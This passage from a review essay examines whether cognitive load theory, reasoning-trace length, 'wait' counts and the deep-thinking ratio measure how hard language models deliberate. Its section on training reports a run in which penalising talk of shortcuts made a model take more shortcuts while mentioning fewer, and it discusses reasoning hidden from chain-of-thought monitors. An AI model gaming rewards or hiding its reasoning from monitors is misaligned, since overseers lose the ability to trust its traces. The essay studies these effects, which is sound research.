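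In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) added irrelevant text to multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Adapala defines intrinsic load as the number of relevant tokens and extraneous load as the number of irrelevant ones, and predicts that accuracy will fall sharply once the sum exceeds the model's working memory capacity, but never estimates that capacity. Counting tokens gives the two loads a common unit, which the 1998 theory lacked. But it doesn't account for element interactivity, so a long list of unrelated facts counts as a heavier load than a short rule whose parts all depend on each other.

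Three of the five models scored 0% even on clean prompts, so irrelevant text could not lower their accuracy. The clearest results came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy fell gradually from 85% on clean prompts to 82%, 78% and 72% as the irrelevant text increased. With neutral filler of matching length, accuracy was 82%, and Adapala concludes that the drop was caused by the text's irrelevance rather than its length. But the filler came from unrelated literature, so it was irrelevant too. By the paper's definition it added the same extraneous load, so the definition cannot explain why one kind of irrelevant text lowered accuracy more than another.

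The most careful of these studies leaves out germane load. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept each problem fixed and changed its presentation in five ways, such as adding distractors, setting a second task or shuffling the statements. Mixing the statements of a mathematics problem with those of other problems lowered average accuracy across five models from 89.5% to 55.1%. One of the five changes is harder to class as presentation because it replaced a stated fact with one that the model had to infer, which arguably adds a step to the problem.

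The team then tried to measure the load inside the model. They trained a small network to distinguish the low-load version of a problem from the high-load version, using 30 features of the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt. They also checked whether the network's score responded to difficulty. Harder problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in mathematics and 56.6 in analogies, but moved the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, up in one case and down in the other. This is a convincing single dissociation, because the fall in accuracy shows that the problems were harder.

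Whether the score measures a load is less clear. The network learned to recognise particular changes to a prompt, and a detector of shuffled text or added tasks would pass the same test. If the five changes created one common load, a network trained on four should recognise the fifth. When tested on the change left out of training, the network ranked the high-load prompt above the low-load one only 65% of the time on average (chance is 50%), and for three of the changes it was close to chance. The score also almost perfectly separated prompts with a second task from those without one, although one such task, keeping three words in memory, did not lower accuracy in mathematics. Like the questionnaires for germane load, the score may measure several things under one name.

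Gupta and colleagues made a second version of the score by training it to predict the fall in accuracy. This version predicted well on new problems, but it cannot explain why accuracy fell, because it is defined by that fall. They then altered the hidden states of two models to lower this score. Results on questions about long documents improved by an average of 0.42 points out of 100, compared with a change of −0.03 for a random alteration. This kind of intervention is the right sort of test, but the gain was small and was more than twice its standard error in only one of the twelve settings.

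*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers load from two existing quantities. Attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention over the prompt, rose with the difficulty of arithmetic problems. Perplexity, which is high when a model finds the correct answer improbable, fell from 120.5 to 85.4 on hard tasks as instructions became more complex, and rose from 3.37 to 3.45 on easy ones. The researchers interpreted the fall as instructions relieving load and the tiny rise as instructions adding extraneous load. Cognitive load theory can accommodate both changes, but the experiment measured how improbable the model found the answer as the instructions varied, and the researchers inferred load from that.

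They call the comparison with working memory a "design analogy", and used it to build a system in which several models work as agents and divide a task. The system did better on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and worse on simple instructions. This result is useful, but anyone who thinks that coordination adds overhead would predict it without a theory of load.

*Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (Zhang, 2025) repeats the circular definition of germane load. It defines germane load as the reasoning steps that "directly contribute to the final answer", and counts unhelpful or redundant steps as extraneous. Germane load can therefore never be wasted, because any step that doesn't help is extraneous by definition. Zhang proposes to identify the productive tokens by how much attention links them to the question. This would avoid the circularity if someone showed independently that these tokens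 contribute to the answer.

One of Zhang's methods also prompts the model to rate a problem's complexity from 1 to 10 and set its token budget accordingly. If the model then writes more on problems it rated as complex, it may only be following the instruction. Zhang reports token savings of up to 45% with no loss of accuracy, which would be useful even if the three loads did not exist.

### How far the comparison with learners holds

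Language models have no known equivalent of a fixed working memory, and these papers do not agree on what would take its place. Adapala assumes a capacity in tokens, and Shang and colleagues assume an "attention budget". *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) likens the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, to working memory "without a capacity ceiling". If there is no ceiling, the theory's idea of overload does not apply. The drop in accuracy often seen with longer prompts is weak evidence of a fixed capacity, because longer prompts also contain more wrong facts for the model to pick up.

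Cognitive load theory is also about learning. A model's parameters normally stay the same while it answers, so solving a problem doesn't create anything like a schema in long-term memory. The text it has written can help with the next problem, but only while that text remains in the context window.

In other ways, models are much easier to study. A student can see a lesson for the first time only once, so DeLeeuw and Mayer had to compare students who saw on-screen text with others who did not. Gupta and colleagues could give both versions of a problem to the same model, with no memory of the first to affect the second. They could also alter the model's hidden states, and did not have to ask how hard a problem felt.

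These advantages remove a lot of noise, but the main problem with germane load was that its questionnaires gave consistent scores without measuring a separate load. Although a token count is more consistent than any questionnaire, it could still be measuring wordiness instead of effort.

Measurements of cognitive load types became circular because researchers looked at the test score before deciding what kind of load there had been, and the same can happen with a language model. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, once in 400 tokens and once in 900. A researcher might call the extra 500 tokens "deliberation" if only the longer answer is right, and "overthinking" if only the shorter one is. Either description could be correct, but choosing between them by checking the answer repeats the way researchers once used "germane" and "extraneous". With a model, researchers can instead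 remove the 500 tokens, have the model answer again from what is left, and see whether its answer changes, regardless of whether it is right.

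## Length of the reasoning trace as a measure of deliberation

A longer trace means more computation, and many researchers take it to mean more deliberation too. They are right only if the model uses the extra text to weigh or derive something that affects the answer.

Some of the best evidence that length matters comes from *s1* (2025), which lengthened a model's traces by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. *s1* treated the tokens in a trace as a measure of the computation the model spent. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, with reasoning reaching about 7,320 tokens. The gains from such methods eventually flattened out. Most other studies let the model decide how much to write and look at which problems get the longest traces.

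### Longer traces on harder problems

The best-known comparison with people is by de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 problems for which they had human response times, and checked whether the problems that took people longest also got the longest traces. Hu and Wang report that the correlation between trace length and response time averaged .57 within the seven tasks and was .97 between the task averages. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In the ARC challenge, the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

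The figure of .97 is less informative than it looks because it is based on only seven points, one for each task. Hu and Wang dropped ARC and found a between-task correlation of about .89 in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. With six points, the approximate 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from .28 to .99. The within-task figure of .57 is based on many more problems and implies that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times (.57² = .32). In Hu and Wang's own tests, the within-task correlations ranged from .24 to .91, depending on the model and the task.

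Trace length also rises with difficulty when difficulty is measured by how often models fail. On *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark for efficient reasoning, nine settings of OpenAI models generally used more tokens on problems with lower pass rates. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reports that token use grew roughly exponentially with a calibrated difficulty score. However, its totals include prompt tokens, so longer questions would raise them even if the models wrote no more.

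Prompt length could distort the comparison with people as well. People need more time to read a long problem, and a model may write more about it simply because there is more to restate. Suppose trace length correlates at .57 with response time and .60 with prompt length, while prompt length correlates at .67 with response time. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of prompt length, is

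(.57 − .60 × .67) / √((1 − .60²)(1 − .67²)) ≈ .28

so about half of the original correlation would be gone. Only the .60 is invented. The .57 is the within-task average from de Varda's study, and the .67 comes from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Its researchers did remove the influence of prompt length, and the larger GPT-OSS model's token counts still clearly correlated with people's response times. Reading time therefore cannot explain the whole match.

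Hu and Wang also compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as adding three numbers instead of two, or having to carry a digit. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 comparisons are closer to 16 separate results, because each was repeated at three effort settings, and the settings barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. But at the low setting, the models wrote more on the harder version in all 16 comparisons, which is strong evidence against the idea that models are equally wordy about everything.

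### What the match with human response times supports

A solver that writes out every step of an addition will write more for three numbers than for two. The extra text may all be necessary, but it needn't involve deliberation. The number of steps could therefore produce much of the match in arithmetic, even if the model considers every step equally carefully.

Hu and Wang describe other doubts that critics raised about de Varda's study. Vankov and colleagues found that the larger GPT-OSS model wrote long traces even for "2 + 2 = ?", and suggested that length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang think this happens mainly with trivial problems. Both sides could be right. If training made a model add 200 unnecessary tokens to every answer, the problems would stay in the same order by length, so the token count could still rank them by difficulty while greatly overstating the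 amount of reasoning behind each answer.

Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a bird and a car can both arrive sooner when the route is shorter. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming people and models use the same step-by-step procedure. They think the match between people's response times and models' token counts reflects what a problem demands of any sensible solver. If they are right, the two measures agree because both depend on the problem, and the agreement supports using length to rank problems by demand but doesn't show what the model did with the tokens.

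Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a difference between people and models that these correlations hide. Wang compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. People spent less time when they got it wrong, while models wrote more. Some invented figures show how this can happen even though both spend more on the harder problem:

| | Easy problem, right | Easy problem, wrong | Hard problem, right | Hard problem, wrong |
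|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, seconds | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| Model, tokens | 200 | 350 | 1,500 | 2,400 |

Averaging the figures for each problem gives a close match between people and models, even though people's failures are their shortest attempts and the model's are its longest. Wang's title suggests this is because people who are failing tend to give up, while models tend to carry on. Some of the human pattern could also come from differences between people, if careless participants are both quick and often wrong, whereas repeated attempts by a model all come from the same model.

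An unusually long trace on a given problem is often a sign that the model is having trouble. The model may be working hard to resolve the difficulty, or it may be repeating itself.

### More tokens and worse answers

A longer reasoning trace does not necessarily mean more useful deliberation. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. Some tasks surrounded a simple counting question with irrelevant details. For example, a model had to count an apple and an orange after reading a probability about which varieties they were. Anthropic's Claude models were increasingly distracted by these details as they reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on hours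 of study, the sensible predictor, and more on facts only loosely related to grades.

The researchers designed these tasks to produce failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. They also don't show that the extra reasoning had no effect on the answer. A model whose reasoning leads it to use an irrelevant probability has derived something that affected its answer, which is deliberation by the definition used here, even though it is bad deliberation. The results are evidence against using length to measure reasoning quality, and they suggest that accuracy shouldn't be used to decide whether a model deliberated.

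*OckBench* makes that mistake. On problems that models rarely solved, token use varied a great deal and was often high. The paper calls this "a direct form of overthinking", but it infers the overthinking from the wrong answers.

Other studies found extra length where it brought little benefit. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports that turning on reasoning mode in small models that answer questions about images roughly doubled the typical number of tokens on easy questions, where it helped least. The longer traces on hard questions were more often useful. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what models cost to run, raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the "high" to the "xhigh" effort setting increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5% on a set of difficult science questions. If the other costs stayed the same, the cost of reasoning rose by about 80%. Across the models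 in that study, higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

Comparing different models by length is even riskier. *OckBench* found that scaling up within the Qwen3.5 family improved accuracy and cut output length by a factor of 4.4. The smaller model may have needed more steps or had more mistakes to repair, so its longer output doesn't show that it was more thoughtful. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the deep-thinking ratio, also found token counts to be an unreliable guide to accuracy.

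### Counting "wait" and "hmm"

Some researchers look for signs of deliberation in the words of the trace. Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" before rechecking a step or trying another approach, so a count of these words might measure deliberation better than total length does.

One way to test whether a model needs words such as "wait" in its reasoning is to block them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) did this with NoWait, a method that makes the model choose another word whenever it would have written one of 15 listed words. The list was based on the most frequent words in 32 runs of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition. Across five model families, NoWait shortened traces by up to 27% to 51%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

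The words were therefore mostly unnecessary, but the reconsidering they introduce may still matter. A model that cannot write "wait" can still write "checking this step" and find the same mistake. To learn whether the checks matter, a researcher would have to remove them as well as the words that introduce them. The result does show that a count of "wait" can fall to zero while accuracy hardly changes, so the count is a poor measure of any deliberation that accuracy depends on. This contrasts with *s1*, where adding "Wait" improved results. The word may help when a model is about to stop too early, but do little in the middle of a trace that would have continued anyway.

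*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) argues more strongly that such words can trap a model in repeated self-doubt. The 6,023 responses it examined contained an average of 106 "thinking tokens" each, and 37% of these tokens were "wait". In the 100 responses with the most "waits", the model had given the word an average probability of .88 where it appeared, which the paper regards as overconfidence.

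A habit would produce high probabilities, but so would a mistake in the previous line that made "wait" the natural next word. The sample also includes only places where the model wrote "wait", which favours places where the word was likely. The counts are also hard to reconcile. An average of 106 tokens, 37% of them "wait", is about 39 "waits" per response, yet the 100 responses with the most "waits" contain only 492 in total, or about 5 each. The researchers may have counted them differently in the two analyses. Comparing the probability of "wait" after a correct step with its probability after an incorrect one would be more informative. If the two were about the same, the word would be a habit.

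### When the answer is settled before the trace ends

Researchers usually test whether part of a trace changed the answer by cutting the trace off partway through, making the model answer immediately, and checking whether that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace.

Lanham and colleagues used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), before the current kind of reasoning model existed. Cutting the reasoning short often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics problems and found that models typically reached their final answer well before their last steps.

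An early match is also ambiguous. A model may have a .5 probability of answering correctly after 300 tokens and a .95 probability after 1,000. If it is forced to answer once at each point, the two answers could be the same even though the later text made the model much more reliable. Forcing many answers at each point would reveal the difference.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had the model skip the thinking stage and write its solution directly. On MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove, the model solved 34.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and full thinking, using about 744,000 tokens in total. With several attempts at each and no thinking, it solved 36.4% using about 190,000. On ProofNet, a harder set, it solved 5.5% with thinking and 6.9% with several attempts without thinking, which again used about a quarter of the tokens.

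The comparison favours the short answers because a proof checker could identify any attempt that worked. Several attempts are less useful when no checker exists. The solutions written without the thinking stage may also contain reasoning. But the experiment shows that a thinking stage can use many tokens even when there is a more efficient way to get the same result, so it is difficult to treat the token count as a measure of how much deliberation a problem needed.

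### Can meaningless tokens do the same work?

Each additional token gives a model another pass through its layers, so a trace might help even if its words mean nothing. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length. The dots did not produce the improvement that written reasoning did, so the content mattered for those models.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no written reasoning. They trained small models to solve two artificial problems, using only filler dots before the answer, that the models could not solve when they had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots took specially designed training examples, which may be why ordinary models of the time gained nothing from them.

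Together, these results distinguish two things that a longer trace supplies, more computation and written intermediate results that later steps can use. A useful control is to compare a trace with filler of the same length. If the answers are equally good, the extra computation was enough, and the text is not a record of how the model used it. If the real trace leads to better answers, its content contributed something, though the visible argument might not be the reason. Some critics that Hu and Wang discuss suggest that the text can steer what the model writes next without faithfully describing the computation behind it.

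### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Token counts don't measure the reasoning a model does in its hidden states, and recent models can do a good deal of it there. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write a chain of thought (CoT), another name for the reasoning trace. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The question length at which the best models reach this success rate had roughly doubled every year since 2019. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure for a newer OpenAI model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tests. Redwood's earlier median prediction was 7 minutes by 2028.

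A measure based on trace length would score all of these answers as zero deliberation. Some of them may have needed only recall, which models do faster than people. But the follow-up reports large gains on tasks where recall alone would not be enough, because they need several steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find the next.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentioned reports that GPT-6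 Astra is a looped transformer. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at most things, so the correlation alone doesn't show that perplexity is the cause. Whatever the cause, if a new model writes half as much as its predecessor on the same problems, it may have deliberated less, or it may have done more of its reasoning without writing it out.

### How training changes the trace

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Hu and Wang cite a study of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's traces. The smaller models apparently learned the long, step-by-step form better than when to use it, since the average correlation between trace length and human response times fell from .64 to .34.

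*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clearer case, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google's safety report, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of the run, which was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

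The use of these words fell even more than open discussion of shortcuts did. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 88.8 of which were mentioned in the trace, there would be 126 at the end, with about 80 mentioned. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, so most of the drop in these words must have come from the model using fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the amount of such talk stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

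Google could detect the problem because it could recognise shortcuts from the solutions themselves. Someone who only counted the words would have reported a great improvement. The run concerned what a trace mentions, not how long it is, but the lesson probably applies to length too. Developers have good commercial reasons to reward short traces, and a model trained that way could learn to lower its token count by reasoning less, writing the same reasoning more briefly or leaving part of it unwritten.

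Such pressure doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, and found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the traces, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make traces less useful to monitors. Training can also make a trace carry more information about the model's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that does this without telling the model which behaviour a monitor is looking for. The method increased the amount of reasoning that affects the output and helped monitors predict behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The relation between a trace and the computation behind it therefore depends partly on training, so a researcher who has validated a token count on one version of a model has to check it again on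 the next.

### What length can index

For a single version of a standard model, the length of the whole output is a good measure of the computation performed, especially if the researcher adjusts for the extra computation each token requires as the text grows. Length is also a reasonable guide to which problems demand more of that model. To use it this way, a researcher should keep the effort setting and prompt format fixed, adjust for prompt length and the number of steps a full solution has to write out, and average over many runs. Reporting right and wrong answers separately also helps, because average length may rise only because the model failed more often.

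Even with these controls, length does not measure deliberation. To measure it, researchers have to change the text of the trace and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens per problem on two sets of 100 problems. When researchers cut the last 600 tokens of each trace and have the model answer several times from what remains, its most common answer changes on 3 problems in the first set and 40 in the second. The figures stay the same when they replace the missing text with filler of the same length. The two sets have the same token count, but the later part of the trace affected the answer far more often in the second, and it did so because of what the model wrote there.

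## Settling depth as a measure of thinking effort

A token count cannot show how a model's layers produced each token. To address this, Chen and colleagues proposed the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) in February 2026, which measures the share of tokens that settle only in late layers. In a plain-language summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, they say they wanted to tell whether an AI is "genuinely thinking hard" or only being wordy.

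### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to the hidden state from an earlier layer:

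prediction at layer l = softmax(W × hidden state at layer l)

The result is what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranking first at the last layer.

### From predictions to a ratio

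DTR requires a number for how far each layer's prediction is from the final one. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical. It reaches its maximum when they have no possible token in common. That maximum is 1 if the logarithms in H are to base 2, and about 0.69 if they are natural logarithms. For this reason *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), which uses the same divergence to train models, divides it by log 2. Chen's paper does not give the base, but it must be 2 or an equivalent scaling, because one of the thresholds the researchers tried was 0.75. With natural logarithms every token would pass that threshold at the first layer.

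A token settles at the first layer where D is no greater than a threshold g, normally 0.5. This requirement is fairly loose. If the final layer is certain of a token, D falls to 0.5 once a middle layer gives that token a probability of about 29%. A threshold of 0.25 would require about 58%, and 0.75 only about 10%.

The depth fraction ρ, normally 0.85, determines which layers count as deep. The first deep layer is ρ times the number of layers, rounded up. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so a token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in layers 31 to 36. If 170 tokens in a 1,000-token response settle there, the response's DTR is 0.17.

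Here are invented distances for two tokens in a ten-layer model, where only layers 9 and 10 count as deep.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | .98 | .97 | .95 | .92 | .88 | .81 | .72 | .64 | .42 | 0 |
| Token B | .96 | .91 | .80 | .45 | .70 | .84 | .78 | .61 | .30 | 0 |

Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 moves token A's settling layer from 9 to 7, so it no longer counts as a deep-thinking token, even though the model's computation is the same.

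Token B comes close to the final prediction at layer 4, moves away, and comes back at layer 9. DTR does not count it as deep, though a measure of sustained revision would be expected to. In a step meant to make the definition strict, the paper replaces the distance at each layer with the smallest distance so far, and takes the first layer where this running minimum is no greater than g. But the running minimum first falls to g or below at the same layer as the distance itself, so the step changes nothing, and DTR still does not count what happens to token B after layer 4.

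A stricter rule would require the prediction to stay close to the final one from the settling layer onwards. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, uses a rule of this kind, under which a token settles at the first layer from which the top prediction always matches the final one. By this rule, 85% of the tokens from GPT-OSS-20B settled in the top quarter of the layers. In the two sample responses in Chen's paper, which come from the larger GPT-OSS model, the DTR is 14% and 19%. These figures are not directly comparable because the models, texts and cut-offs differ, but they suggest that how common "deep thinking" appears to be depends heavily on the rule.

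### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested DTR on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels; Qwen3-30B-Thinking; and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times.

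For each of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by DTR into five equal bins and calculated the correlation between DTR and accuracy across the bins. They did the same for token count and several measures of the model's confidence. Self-certainty, the best of these, is higher when the model's predictions are further from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

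| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| DTR | .687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | .605 | 3 |
| Reversed token count | .594 | 3 |
| Negative entropy | .571 | 4 |
| Log probability | .527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | .219 | 10 |

DTR has the highest average and the fewest negative results. It did better than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations and better than reversed token count in 20.

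Correlations across five bins can look much stronger than the relation they summarise. Suppose accuracy in the five bins is 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although accuracy differs by only four percentage points between the lowest and highest bins. Across individual responses, the correlation between the bin a response falls in and whether it is right would be about .04. The correlation of .687 shows that accuracy tended to rise with DTR in a fairly straight line, but not how much it rose.

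Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, so log probability and negative perplexity, the last two rows of the table, put responses in the same order. They should produce the same five bins with the same accuracies. Yet their average correlations are .527 and .219, presumably because this kind of correlation also depends on how far apart the bins are on the scale. If rescaling one measure can change its average by .31, DTR's lead of .08 over self-certainty does not show that it is the better predictor.

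The comparison with reversed token count depends mainly on one model variant. On three of the four benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B at the low reasoning level was more accurate when it wrote more, so reversing the token count gave negative correlations. In every other combination of variant and benchmark, shorter responses were more accurate. Without that variant's four results, the average correlation is .75 for reversed token count and .68 for DTR. This shows that the ranking is fragile, but leaving out a variant after seeing its results would be a poor way to choose between the measures.

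The same variant also provides some of the best evidence for DTR. Where GPT-OSS-120B did better with longer responses, DTR still correlated positively with accuracy, at .93, .98 and .31. Brevity cannot explain those correlations. It could still explain part of the correlation elsewhere, because longer responses lower the ratio if the added tokens settle early. The researchers could check this by comparing responses of similar length.

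### Does higher accuracy mean more effort?

None of these correlations tests whether DTR measures effort. The researchers rely mainly on accuracy to show that the measure works, but effort can end in failure. The argument for the name is that a prediction needed more thinking if it kept changing into the last layers, and nothing in the definition of DTR implies that a higher value should produce right answers.

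They also used accuracy to choose the measure's settings. They compared three values of g and four of ρ, using GPT-OSS-20B's answers to GPQA-Diamond, and preferred g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85 because these gave a reliable trend and high correlations. By their own definition, lowering ρ adds layers to the deep region and can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged, although they write that it lowers the ratio. Setting the threshold g to 0.25 gave a flatter trend, and the researchers suggest that this lets in tokens that took less computation. Their evidence is the weaker correlation with accuracy, but a threshold can be right for detecting effort and still predict accuracy badly.

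An appendix chooses the distance in the same way, using GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level.

| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | .869 | .895 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | .633 | .172 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −.698 | .409 |

The researchers say these results justify their choice. They also object to the Kullback–Leibler divergence for reasons that don't depend on the results, since it is asymmetric and numerically unstable. Still, all three versions measure how far a layer is from the final layer, and on AIME 2025 one of them reverses the relation with accuracy. If each version measured effort reasonably well, they should agree more closely. Choosing the one that best predicts right answers gives a better predictor, but it comes close to how cognitive load researchers once identified germane load by its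 results.

Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to reversed token count, calling its improvement over token count "purely post hoc" because someone reversed the sign after noticing that shorter responses were often more accurate. This objection only partly applies to DTR. Its rationale doesn't involve accuracy, and the researchers use one definition, with the same settings, for all 32 combinations. However, the rationale does not predict the sign of the correlation. If responses with a high DTR had been less accurate, the researchers could have said that models overthink individual tokens as well as whole problems. Herrmann and colleagues gave roughly this explanation when their rival measure of effort turned out to be lower for correct answers.

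The positive correlation between DTR and accuracy is harder to interpret because a measure of effort should increase with demand. Suppose a benchmark contains easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. If hard questions call for more effort and DTR measures effort, the bins with the highest DTR should contain mostly hard questions and have the lowest accuracy, so the correlation should be negative. A positive correlation suggests that DTR is no higher on hard questions, or that differences between attempts at the same question outweigh the effect of difficulty.

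This assumes that each bin mixes responses to different questions, as the paper's description implies. If the researchers sorted the responses to each question separately, difficulty was the same in every bin, and the correlation can't show whether DTR varies with difficulty. Plotting each question's average DTR against the model's failure rate on that question would show whether it does.

The reasoning levels offer a more direct test, because a higher level should lead to more effort. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower DTR but better accuracy at higher levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher levels move computation from depth to length, with the model writing more tokens that each need less revision. They add that DTR may not be comparable between models or between modes of one model. The shift from depth to length is plausible, but it would mean that DTR measures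 something like the intensity of processing per token, so total effort could rise while DTR falls.

The two sample responses show how much this matters. Both are attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at the same geometry problem from AIME 2025.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27,724 | 3,725 |
| DTR | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Deep-thinking tokens | about 3,850 | about 710 |

The last row is the product of the other two. The right answer has the higher ratio, but the wrong one contains more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens. If each of these tokens represents hard thinking, the model thought much harder when it failed. The wrong answer ended with a remark about limited time and a guess. Studies of human learners distinguish average load from accumulated load for the same reason, and the ratio alone measures only the average.

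### Other reasons for late settling

A token may settle late because of its type. In one example from Chen's paper, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly early layers, while numbers after "+" or "=" and the symbols of the final answer settled late. The answer "13" began to appear in earlier layers after the model had first written it.

Some of this fits with effort, since computing a sum usually takes more work than writing "and" or repeating the result. But it also means that DTR may mostly reflect how a response is written. Suppose 60% of numbers and symbols settle late, compared with 5% of ordinary words. A response that is 25% numbers and symbols would have a DTR of 18.8%, and one that is 16% would have a DTR of 13.8%. These invented proportions nearly reproduce the gap between the two geometry answers, even though the model works equally hard on each kind of token in both.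 A researcher could rule this out by comparing numbers with numbers and words with words.

The distance also depends on how sure the model is at the final layer. If a middle layer spreads its prediction evenly over 100 words and the final layer is certain of one of them, the distance is .96, and the token has not settled. If the final layer instead spreads its prediction evenly over 50 of them, the distance is only .31, and the token has settled by the usual threshold. An unsure model may therefore have a low DTR because its final predictions are nearly as vague as its early ones. Confidence predicts accuracy by itself, as the table of correlations shows, so this could account for some of DTR's success. It can't account for all of it, because models are often very sure of words like "and", which settle early.

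Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026) list DTR among measures of confidence in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, but do not test it. They also propose a new confidence score that uses the logit lens in nearly the opposite way. The score is high when the later middle layers already give the chosen token a high probability, which would tend to make DTR low. Comparing the two measures on the same responses would show which better predicts correct answers.

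The logit lens can be misleading because it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last layer, which may be false. A model might have worked out by layer 15 that the next token is "13" but store this in a form that W cannot read until layer 32. The token would then appear to settle late, even though only its format changed after layer 15. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer, so that the corrected hidden state predicts the final output as well as possible. If the tokens that settle late under the logit lens settle much earlier under the tuned lens, their late settling is better explained by format than by thinking.

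A smaller uncertainty is whether Chen's lens rescales the hidden state before multiplying it by W, as models of this type do. Hu includes that step for every layer, but Chen's formula leaves it out. The omission may only be shorthand, but skipping the step in practice could change how spread out the early predictions are, and therefore when tokens settle.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

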